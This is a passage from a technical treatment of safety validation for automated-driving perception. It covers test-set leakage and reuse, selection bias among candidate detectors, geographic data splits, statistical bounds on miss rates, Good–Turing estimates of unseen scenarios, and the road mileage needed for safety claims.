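Setting the labelling rules late causes a similar problem. If annotators have not decided whether scooter riders count as pedestrians, and the detector misses scooter riders, the team has an incentive to decide that they don't.

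When a team chooses its test recordings late, near-copies of test scenes can leak into the training data. Neighbouring video frames are the most obvious example, because at 30 frames a second a pedestrian walks only about 5 centimetres between frames. For the same reason, Cappi and colleagues want artificially altered copies of an image kept in the same set as the original.

Leakage can also happen through people. A developer who learns that the detector missed a cyclist in a particular underpass may send a car to record more cyclists there. The training data then includes images very similar to the test images, though not the test images themselves, and the score on that test case will rise by more than the detector's ability to find cyclists in other underpasses.

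### Picking the best of fifty candidates

A test score can overstate how well a detector performs even if nobody has tampered with the data. Developers usually train many versions of a detector and keep the one with the best score, which is partly due to luck.

Suppose 50 candidates all have a true miss rate of 5%, and the team scores each on the same 2,000 encounters. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

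√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0049,

or about half a percentage point. Among 50 independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest lies on average 2.25 standard errors below the mean. The best candidate will therefore score around 5 − 2.25 × 0.49 ≈ 3.9%, although it is no better than the other 49. On new data its expected miss rate is again 5%.

If the limit on the miss rate is 4%, a detector with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 2% chance of passing. If 50 such detectors are tested, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

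The calculation assumes that the candidates make their errors independently. In practice they share training data and design, so they tend to miss the same pedestrians. If the test set happens to contain few pedestrians who are hard to detect, all 50 scores improve together and no candidate gains an advantage. Fifty identical detectors would all get the same score, so selecting among them would have no effect.

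Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar real models are. They compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong about an image. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if the models had made their errors independently. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. If every pair of detectors has the same correlation *ρ*, the advantage from selection shrinks by a factor of about √(1 − *ρ*):

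| Correlation between the detectors' errors | Expected best score among 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 5.0% |

Versions of a single detector that differ only in a few settings probably belong near the bottom of the table. But shared errors reduce only the bias from selection, so all the versions can still look better than they are if the test set happens to be easy.

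### Testing, adjusting and testing again

The discussion so far assumes that the 50 candidates existed before the team looked at any scores. Developers more often test a model, change it in response to the score and test it again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that reusing a test set this way can make its scores badly overstate how well the model performs on new data.

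One experiment used 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 attributes and one of two labels assigned at random, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Half the points were used for training and the other half were held back. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that were weakly correlated with the labels in the training data, and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-back data. The analyst then combined 500 of these attributes into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both halves but did no better than guessing on fresh data.

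The analyst never trained on the held-back data and used them only to confirm findings. But each confirmed attribute matched the held-back labels slightly better than chance by coincidence, and the effects of 500 such matches added up. Developers do much the same thing when they try hundreds of small changes to a detector and keep those that improve the test score.

Mania and colleagues summarise the theory in two formulas. If a team chooses *k* models without using the *n* test examples, the largest error in the scores is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If it chooses each model based on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(*k* / *n*). Going from 50 models to 5,000 increases the first formula's value by about half and the second's tenfold.

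The second figure is a worst case, which requires a strategy designed to exploit the test set. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), a known attack reaches this worst case when there are only two possible labels, and more classes offer some protection. A test that records each pedestrian as found or missed is close to the two-label case, so it probably gets little of that protection.

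One solution is to restrict what developers learn from each test. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developers and the held-back data:

1. The developers submit a model, and the algorithm computes its score on the training data and on the held-back data.
2. If the two scores are close, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing else about the held-back data.
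3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-back score with random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm gives no more answers.

The held-back set then remains valid for a very large number of tests, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. However, it also makes the score less precise, by up to 4 percentage points with the settings used in that experiment. That is far too coarse to check whether a detector misses 4% or 5% of pedestrians.

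A second algorithm from the same paper, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no, and the reasoning behind it also applies to release tests. Suppose a test team tells the developers only whether a candidate has passed, and testing stops at the first pass. After each "fail", the developers know too little to tailor their next candidate to the test images. If every candidate has a true miss rate of 5% and so a 2% chance of passing by luck, the chance that one of ten passes is at most 10 × 2% = 20%. If the test team also hands over the missed encounters, the developers can tune the next model to them, and this limit no longer holds.

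An assessor should therefore ask how many candidates a team has tested, including those that failed. A 20% chance is too high for a safety case, so the team also needs a limit on the number of attempts or a stricter threshold for later ones. Pass-or-fail answers also make debugging harder, because developers who don't know what went wrong have to find the fault in their own data.

### A rebuilt test set for ImageNet

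Researchers had tested models on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade. If reusing a test set were as harmful in practice as in theory, the published scores should have been badly inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images, using photographs from the same website and period and following the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. They did the same with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images.

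Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes:

- Models may have become adapted to the old test images through reuse.
- The new images may differ systematically from the old ones.
- The new sample may be harder by chance.

Chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. Reuse of the old test set was also an unlikely explanation. The developers of recent models had seen the most earlier scores, so reuse should have affected those models most. But each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation is a difference between the images in the two sets. When the researchers selected only the easiest images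 from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

Small differences in how people picked the images changed the scores by more than ten points, whereas choosing the best of 50 candidate models raised the score by only about one point through luck. A team can therefore raise its score far more by setting the rules for selecting images after seeing results than by testing too many models on the same test set, so the specification, including the rules for discarding images, is the most important thing to fix early.

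Whether a test set can be reused safely also depends on its size. The ImageNet set that researchers reused contains 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that a team that chose its models in advance could score 257,397 of them on this set and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. With 2,000 encounters and a miss rate of 5%, the team could score only one detector with the same 95% chance.

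Choosing a model by its test results distorts the reported miss rate even more in small condition cells. If a test set contains 100 wheelchair users at night and 50 independent candidate models each miss 5% of them on average, there is an 85% chance that the best candidate misses at most one. A team that chose its model by the result in this cell would then report a miss rate of at most 1%.

### Training and test drives on the same streets

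In driving data, leakage has had clearer effects than reuse. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, examined online mapping, in which a model draws lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings from current sensor data. They found that 85.5% of the test samples in nuScenes were recorded within 5 metres of a training sample, as were 41.9% of those in Argoverse 2, another public collection.

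These data sets were split by time so that the same vehicle would not appear in the same position in the training and test data. This is a sensible precaution for testing object detectors, but the recording cars drove the same streets repeatedly, so the same stretch of road can appear in both sets. Whether the two sets are independent therefore depends on what the model has to recognise.

Lilja and colleagues divided the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 data sets again so that training and test data came from different streets of the same cities. The mean average precision of MapTRv2, the best camera-based model on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. In a second experiment, adding more frames from the same training drives improved the nuScenes score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on the new one, which makes memorisation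 the most likely reason for the drop.

The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, as it did for ImageNet, so the flawed split was still of some use for comparing research methods. But a safety case depends on the absolute score, which was nearly three times too high for streets without training data. Researchers have since begun to adopt the corrected split, and *MapLightning* (2026), a newer mapping method, uses it by default.

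Overlap between training and test scenes also affects planners that compute a trajectory from sensor data. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied NAVSIMv1, a widely used benchmark that scores planned trajectories from 0 to 100. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They created a new split with only 0.2% overlap and trained each planner once on each split. They then compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training.

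The three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new split, while a planner without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive, the planner with the largest loss, lost 6.9 points in places where a training drive from the old split had passed and only 0.7 points elsewhere. Training on the old split had therefore improved its driving on familiar streets, but had helped little or not at all on others.

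Most of the six-point loss came from scenes in which the planner failed completely, for example by leaving the road. The share of such scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for another planner, DrivoR. Testing on familiar streets had therefore missed about half of the complete failures.

The evidence is weaker for object detection, which is closer to the pedestrian case. Poh and colleagues also tested SparseDrive, a system that both detects objects and plans, on nuScenes. Its mean average precision for objects fell from 0.418 to 0.328 under a geographic split. But the two versions were tested on different scenes, so part of the drop may come from harder scenes.

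Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, doubt that memorised places explain planners' scores. They trained DrivoR without any scenes from Pittsburgh and then tested it only there. On NAVSIMv2, a later version of the benchmark, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and a third planner. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities.

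The two studies used different kinds of scene. NAVSIMv2 includes rendered views from positions the recording car never occupied, and memorised places may help less in those views. The difference in scenes probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of planner, since DrivoR itself lost 3.4 points on recorded scenes. Test sets for detectors usually consist of recordings, so the results for recorded scenes are more relevant.

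In another experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced the camera images with stored features from earlier drives at the same place, so the planner received its own speed, acceleration and route but no information about the current traffic. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features. In Bench2Drive, a simulator with longer routes and more interaction, it completed only 9.5% of the routes, compared with 30.5% with cameras. A high score on NAVSIMv1 is therefore weak evidence that a planner would react to a pedestrian. A geographic split would not fix this, because a planner can also infer the road layout from the current images without using the traffic in them.

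Testing on streets where the developers recorded training data can be legitimate for a robotaxi that serves only those streets, because the test matches its operational design domain. However, Poh and colleagues found cases in which models reproduced a place's labelled layout even though the cameras showed a different one, which could be dangerous after roadworks. For a car sold to drive anywhere in a country, the team should assign whole districts to either training or testing before it sends out the recording cars.

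### Separate data and separate teams

The three data sets in AMLAS address both selection and leakage:

| Data set | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | developers | train models and adjust their settings, as often as they like |
| Internal test data | developers | compare finished candidates and choose one for release |
| Test set ("verification data") | independent testers | judge the chosen candidate |

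In the stop-sign example by Paterson and colleagues, the developers train many models and score them on the internal test data. Several meet the requirements. The developers plot missed detections against false detections, choose the model with the best trade-off and record their reasons in a log. The testers run a model on the held-back test set only after the developers consider it fit for release.

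With the same 50 candidates, the chosen detector would score about 3.9% on the internal test data, just within a limit of 4%. Its expected score on the held-back set is 5%, because nobody used that set to choose it, so it would almost certainly fail there. Without the held-back set, the team would probably have released it.

Paterson and colleagues require that people independent of the model's development collect and manage the test set. Otherwise, a developer who knows that it contains many foggy scenes might add fog to the training data and neglect snow. Cappi and colleagues go into more detail about how to keep the teams apart:

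- The test set stays secret until the model is fully validated.
- The test team decides how much it can tell the training team without biasing the test.
- Each person gets only the access that their work requires, and designers of the learning algorithm can read the data but not change them.
- Every change to the data has a recorded reason and the name of the person who made it.
- A cryptographic hash protects the data against unnoticed changes. This is a short code computed from the files, which changes if anyone alters even one label.

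An assessor can use the hash to check that the set used for the release test is the one the team froze months earlier. The hash does not show whether anyone looked at the images in the meantime, so the assessor also needs the access records. Separating the teams does not help if both report to a manager whose priority is the launch date.

A failed release test makes it harder to keep development independent of the test set. AMLAS is iterative, and Paterson and colleagues expect engineers to analyse the conditions in which a model failed, revise the requirements if necessary and collect more data. This process improves the detector but also gives the developers information about the held-back set. If they learn that the model failed on half-hidden signs in fog and add such images to the training data, the next candidate is no longer independent of the test. A more detailed analysis makes the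 next result on the same set less reliable.

### New hazards and new recordings

The main objection to fixing a test set early is that engineers do not know all the hazards at the start. They discover some during development, and cars on the road keep encountering others. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, known as a data flywheel, in which software flags cases where the deployed model was probably wrong, annotators relabel them, and developers retrain and redeploy the model. By early 2026, Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving in this way, and Waymo was using a model to flag poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles.

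A test set frozen three years ago contains none of the situations that have appeared on the road since. If electric scooters have become common in that time, a detector could pass the old test and miss every scooter rider. Test sets therefore need to be updated, but this does not justify changing a test after seeing how a candidate performs. Teams can make the updates without doing that.

A team can keep numbered versions of the test set. It freezes version 2 before scoring any candidate for the second release, and records the version with each result. Cappi and colleagues recommend such configuration management whenever a team collects data in several rounds, and they require that the team be able to restore any data used in an earlier test. The team can also change the specification and the thresholds in response to a new hazard, provided that it derives the new values from the hazard and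 records them before testing.

Scores are harder to compare when the test set has more than one version. Suppose an old detector missed 80 of the 2,000 encounters in version 1, or 4%. Version 2 adds 200 encounters with scooter riders, and a new detector misses 70 of the original encounters and 40 of the added ones, or 110 of 2,200, which is 5%. The new detector seems worse. But if the old detector misses 60 of the added encounters, its miss rate on version 2 is 140 of 2,200, or 6.4%, and the new detector is better on both the original and the added encounters. To make this comparison, the team has to keep old models working and retest them on every new version.

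A stricter rule allows additions but no deletions. This stops a team from dropping hard cases, and a failure that engineers have once discovered stays in the test for good. The team still has to correct wrong labels, but it can log each correction and rescore all the models. The rule has several costs:

- The set becomes more expensive to store, maintain and run.
- It keeps cases that no longer matter, such as road signs that a country has abolished.
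- Additions change the mix of hard and easy cases, and with it the overall score, so the team needs a rule for what it may add.

Developers must also choose whether to use fleet recordings for training or testing. If the cars report 20 encounters with wheelchair users at night, the developers will want all 20 for training, because such examples are rare. Any they train on can't then be used in the test set. A fair procedure is to assign each encounter at random before anyone has analysed it, and to keep recordings of the same person or junction in the same set. An even split, however, leaves ten encounters in each set, which may be too few to train the detector well or to test it reliably.

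Neither versions nor additions solve the problem of reuse, since most of each new version consists of encounters on which developers have already seen results. The most thorough remedy is to use a fresh held-back portion for each release. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the total number of test examples this requires:

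*n* = *T* · ln(2*T*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *T* is the number of models tested, *ε* is the permitted error in each score and *δ* is the permitted chance that any score is off by more than *ε*. For an error of one percentage point and a chance of 5%, a single release needs about 18,400 independent encounters, and ten releases need about 300,000. The formula holds for any miss rate. A rate near 5% would require far fewer encounters, but the total would still grow somewhat faster than the number of releases. A company that updates its software every month might not be able to afford this, particularly for rare conditions.

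The team can recover part of the cost by moving each used portion to the internal test data or the development data. It can also combine the approaches by keeping a permanent collection of known failures and adding a smaller fresh portion for each release. The team can then use the permanent collection to check whether old failures have returned, and the fresh portion to get an estimate that earlier results have not influenced.

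To obtain the fresh portions, a team can record one large pool at the start, divide it at random and open one sealed part for each release. Any difference between the parts is then due to chance, so if a detector does well on the old parts and badly on the new one, the developers have probably tuned it to the old ones. Recht and colleagues wanted such a sealed part for ImageNet or CIFAR-10 but knew of none. However, the later parts of the pool are years old when the team opens them. The team can instead make new recordings for each release, which will include scooters and new road layouts. If the score then drops, it is harder to tell whether the developers had tuned the detector to the old data or the roads have become more difficult.

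## What a passed test shows in numbers

Suppose a team runs a single candidate detector on a fresh portion of its test set, and the detector finds every pedestrian. It may still miss people on the road. The result only makes it likely that the miss rate is below some limit, which depends mainly on how many independent encounters the portion contained.

### The limit after a perfect score

A detector that misses each pedestrian with probability *p* gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers look for the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

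(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The resulting *p* is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A detector with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. For 10,000 encounters the bound is 0.03%, and a bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000 encounters.

The 95% describes the test method, not the individual detector. If a supplier submits a hundred detectors that all miss slightly more than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, about five of them will get a perfect score on 30,000 encounters despite violating the limit. The probability that a particular detector meets the limit also depends on what engineers knew about it before the test.

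Good detectors often fail such a test too. One that misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. The team can allow a few misses if it fixes the number beforehand, but it then needs a larger test set to support the same bound of 1 in 10,000:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a detector with half the permitted miss rate passes |
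|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

With so few misses, correcting a single label error can raise the bound by more than half. If the annotators overlooked one pedestrian whom the detector also missed, the correct bound is 4.7/*n* rather than the reported 3/*n*.

### Bounds for single condition cells

A condition cell that holds 10% of a 10,000-encounter test set contains 1,000 encounters, so a perfect score there supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate, ten times the bound for the whole set. The stop-sign detector's table of conditions had 1,296 viable cells. With 50 independent encounters in each, a perfect score would still allow a miss rate of up to 5.8% in any one cell. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 for every cell would take almost 39 million encounters.

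Each of these bounds also has a 5% chance of being too low, so across 20 cells the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%. For 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together, engineers have to replace 3/*n* with about 6/*n*, and for 1,296 cells with about 10/*n*. The correction grows slowly with the number of cells, so the shortage of encounters in each cell is the greater problem.

### Frames that resemble each other

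Test reports often count frames, which makes *n* look much larger, although misses in successive frames tend to occur together. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in similar groups:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of frames, *m* the number of frames per encounter and *r* the correlation between misses in two frames of the same encounter. Consider a test set of 300,000 frames that shows 10,000 pedestrians for one second each, at 30 frames a second. If the detector misses nothing, the bound on its miss rate per frame depends on *r* as follows:

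| Correlation *r* | Effective number of frames | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 76,900 | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 19,400 | 0.015% |
| 0.8 | 12,400 | 0.024% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.030% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound four times weaker. At a correlation of 0.8, recording 60 frames a second instead of 30 would double the number of frames but raise the effective number by less than 1%.

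The formula is conservative for a perfect score. When misses are rare, the chance of at least one miss in an encounter is never less than about *mp* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), so a detector with miss rate *p* is at least as likely to miss someone during the test as the formula assumes. A test without misses can't show whether misses come in runs, so engineers have to estimate *r* from other data, such as the internal test data, where the detector did miss people. If they can't, they should set *r* to 1, which amounts to counting encounters.

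Encounters can also resemble each other. If the 10,000 pedestrians come from 200 drives with 50 pedestrians each, those on the same drive share streets, weather and any dirt on the lens. With a correlation of only 0.05 between encounters on the same drive, the same formula reduces the effective number of encounters from 10,000 to about 2,900 and raises the bound from 0.03% to 0.1%.

Published safety arguments do not always make this correction. In their perception safety case, Salay and colleagues use a 99% confidence interval to allow for sampling error when they estimate how common crowded scenes are. But they treat misses in successive frames as independent over approaches of up to 55 frames, which makes long gaps in detection look much rarer than they probably are.

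*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses road tests of autonomous vehicles and includes the engineers' doubts about independence in the calculation. Doubt about whether failures cluster lowers the confidence that a given amount of testing supports. If the doubt is large enough compared with the engineers' initial confidence in the system, no amount of testing supports the claim.

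### From cells to the road

To estimate the error rate on the road, engineers weight the rate in each cell by the cell's share of real encounters:

overall rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

In the four-cell specification by Kuwajima and colleagues, the permitted errors on pedestrians come to 4 + 4.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 12% overall. A delivery fleet that works mostly at night would have different shares:

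| Condition cell | Errors allowed | Share in the specification | Share for a night fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Fine night | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Rainy day | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Rainy night | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Overall | | 12% | 14% |

The same component, with the same test results, would make errors on 14% of the pedestrians this fleet encounters. The change is small because the limits differ little between day and night.

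The change is larger for a component with a perfect score. If a test set of 10,000 encounters follows the specified shares, a perfect score supports an upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate for any fleet with the same mix. For other fleets, the result rules out only combinations of cell rates that would have produced more than three misses on average. In the worst remaining combination for the night fleet, all three expected misses fall in the 1,000 rainy-night encounters, giving a miss rate of 0.3% in that cell. Rainy nights make up 30% of the fleet's encounters, so its overall bound is 0.3 × 0.3% = 0.09%, three times the bound for the specified mix.

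In general, the bound is three times the largest ratio of a cell's share on the road to its number of test encounters. A test set that concentrates on hard cases can therefore support a good bound for the road, as long as every common condition has enough encounters.

The shares are uncertain, and engineers cannot multiply the share of night driving by the share of rain to get the share of rainy nights, because conditions depend on each other. In the specification by Kuwajima and colleagues, 40% of encounters happen at night and 30% in rain. If the two were independent, 12% would happen on rainy nights, but the table has 10%. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) reports that ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for such dependence. According to the paper, they may argue that a scenario's rarity lowers the risk only if they consider whether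 the conditions that trigger a failure are more common in that scenario.

The shares can also change after release. Kuwajima and colleagues call for continued checks that operating conditions still match the test data. If a robotaxi company extends its service into the night, the old weights no longer apply, even if the software has not changed.

### Estimating the share of unseen encounters

If a condition occurs on the road but not in the test set, the ratio's denominator is zero and there is no bound. Engineers can see the empty cell if the condition is listed. It is harder to estimate how often the car will meet types of scenario that appear nowhere in the recordings.

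The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, makes this possible. Engineers sort the recorded encounters into types, such as combinations of road layout, road users and manoeuvres, and count the types that occur exactly once. If *f*₁ is that number and *n* is the number of encounters, the estimated probability that the next encounter belongs to an unseen type is

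*f*₁ / *n*

With 50 such types in 10,000 encounters, about 0.5% of future encounters will be of types that the recordings do not contain.

If we put the 10,000 encounters in random order, the last one is of a new type only when that type occurs nowhere else in the set. This is true of 50 encounters, so the chance that the last one is new is 50 in 10,000. The chance for the next encounter will be almost the same.

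*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out that the naive alternative, using recorded frequencies as probabilities, leaves no probability for types not yet observed. The Good–Turing estimate corrects this, but it gives only the total probability of the unseen types. The 0.5% might be spread over five types or five thousand, and engineers can't tell from it what they are or how dangerous they would be.

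The estimate also has a sampling error. A common approximation for its standard error is √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) / *n*, where *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. With 25 such types, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, and a cautious engineer would assume an unseen share of about 0.66% instead of 0.5%. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) derives the worst-case error when the number of possible types is known, but nobody knows that number for road traffic.

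### A bound that includes the unseen part

Suppose tests have established that the detector fails in at most 0.1% of encounters of the types in the recordings, and nobody knows how it behaves in the rest. In the worst case, it fails in every unseen type. The overall bound is then

0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 100% ≈ 0.6%

Five sixths of this comes from the uncovered part, so a better detector would hardly lower the bound:

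| Assumption | Overall bound |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.60% |
| Failure rate on covered types is ten times lower | 0.51% |
| Unseen share falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | 0.20% |
| Detector fails in at most 10% of unseen encounters | 0.15% |

The last row is plausible, since a detector may well recognise a pedestrian in a type of scenario that nobody recorded. But engineers need evidence for the 10%, such as tests on scenario types they deliberately left out of training.

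In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) split a model's accuracy in the same way and count a state as covered only if the data contain at least a chosen number of examples of it. Such a minimum makes sense for driving too, because a type that appears four times counts as seen, yet four successful detections are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%.

The combined bound is unnecessary if the 10,000 test encounters are an independent random sample of those on the road and the detector missed none, because the simple bound of 0.03% already includes the unseen types. A detector that failed in all rare types would almost certainly have failed in some of the 50 that occurred once. The combined bound is useful when the two figures come from different sources, for example when engineers test the detector on selected or staged scenarios and count the types in ordinary fleet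 recordings. The test then provides no evidence about types that nobody selected, but engineers can use the recordings to estimate how common those types are.

### Rare events and the definition of a type

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that future driving will resemble the recorded driving. Neither assumption holds exactly. For example, a car that passes a carnival procession may record twelve people in costume within a minute. This single event counts as twelve sightings of the type, which makes the number of types seen once too low. Counting each type at most once per drive and dividing by the number of drives avoids this error, but gives the unseen share per drive instead of per encounter.

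A test on written text gives some idea of the size of such errors. *Forking* (2026) uses the estimate to predict how often new text continues a familiar phrase in a way not found in the training text. The predictions were 86% to 94% of the measured share, and the paper gives departures from independence as one cause. Correcting for a shortfall of the same size would raise the 0.5% to at most about 0.58%. The error could easily be larger for driving data, since a single recording car contributes long stretches of similar traffic.

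The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the types. If all encounters with pedestrians count as one type, nothing is unseen, but if the exact position of every leaf counts, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%. Pal and colleagues showed this effect with data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 observed states and increased the under-supported share. An even finer division put about 95% of the data in states with fewer than five examples.

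That 95% measures how thinly the recorded examples are spread. It does not estimate unseen states, although Pal and colleagues present their method as a Good–Turing framework. They computed their results from the recorded frequencies, which assign zero probability to any state absent from the data. For a safety case, engineers should choose the division into states before they count, and base it on differences that could plausibly change the detector's behaviour.

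More recordings reduce the unseen share, but only slowly when events are heavy-tailed, meaning that many rare types together make up a large part of the total probability. If the number of types with a probability above *x* grows like *x*⁻ᵅ, the unseen share shrinks like *n*⁻⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾. A team with an unseen share of 0.5% after 10,000 encounters would need 250,000 encounters to reduce it to 0.1% if *α* is 0.5, and about 31 million if *α* is 0.8.

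*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive, even when a car handles all the known ones. In that situation, a substantial share of encounters remains unseen. The team could still estimate that share accurately but could do little to lower it.

### Related calculations in automated driving

ISO 21448 is the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it requires that a car be sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no numerical limits.

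The Good–Turing estimate would fit this requirement, but driving researchers seem to have made more use of a related calculation, the coupon collector's problem. It asks how many random draws it takes to collect at least one of every kind. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, apply it to HighD, the drone recordings of German motorways. Their method has three steps:

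1. A neural network sorts the recorded scenarios into a chosen number of categories, and the share of scenarios in each category serves as its probability.
2. The engineers add an imaginary category that has not yet occurred and choose a probability for it.
3. A simulation repeatedly draws scenarios at random until every category has appeared, and finds the number of draws that is enough with, say, 95% certainty.

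Finding a single category with probability *p* again takes about 3/*p* scenarios, or about 30,000 if the category makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios. Finding all of 100 equally rare categories takes about 7.6/*p* scenarios. Roßberg and colleagues discuss the resulting trade-off, in which more categories describe the traffic better but require more data.

The weak point is the probability that engineers assign to the imaginary category. If they set it at 1 in 10,000, they may declare a data set of 30,000 scenarios complete. But if traffic contains 100 further scenario types that each make up 1 in 100,000 scenarios, about 74 of those types will still be missing. Engineers would probably detect this with the Good–Turing estimate, because many of the other 26 types would have occurred exactly once.

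Another problem with using a neural network to define the categories is that it assigns each scenario to the most similar existing category, however poor the match. A car driving the wrong way would therefore count as a familiar scenario unless engineers also check how well each scenario fits its category.

### Counting road miles

Engineers can avoid defining scenario types by driving the complete car on public roads and counting failures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes an example from ISO 21448 in which an emergency braking system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people cause one such collision every 2 million kilometres, the car has to drive about 6 million kilometres without a single false braking. The calculation assumes that false brakings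 are independent and occur at a constant rate. A metal bridge that triggers the brakes every time the car passes under it would violate both assumptions.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing this mileage and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them. They concluded that none can fully replace field tests.

For deaths, the distances are far greater. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to US traffic, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They also calculated the distance needed to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists:

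| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| A rate below that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone.

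The second row relies on a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For a fleet that is 20% safer, the error is small because there would be almost 100 deaths. But for a fleet that is 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

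Fleets have since grown, and by the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. Three crashes over that distance give an upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles, one seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

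Road miles can therefore now support strong claims about injuries, which Kalra and Paddock had considered possible only for fleets much safer than human drivers. The miles do not yet support such claims about deaths alone, and Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a significant result. At 4 million miles a week, the approximate pace Waymo gave in an earlier update, the 11 billion miles would take another 53 years.

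These miles are also evidence only about the conditions in which the fleet drove. Waymo reweights the human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But the comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get little or no snow.

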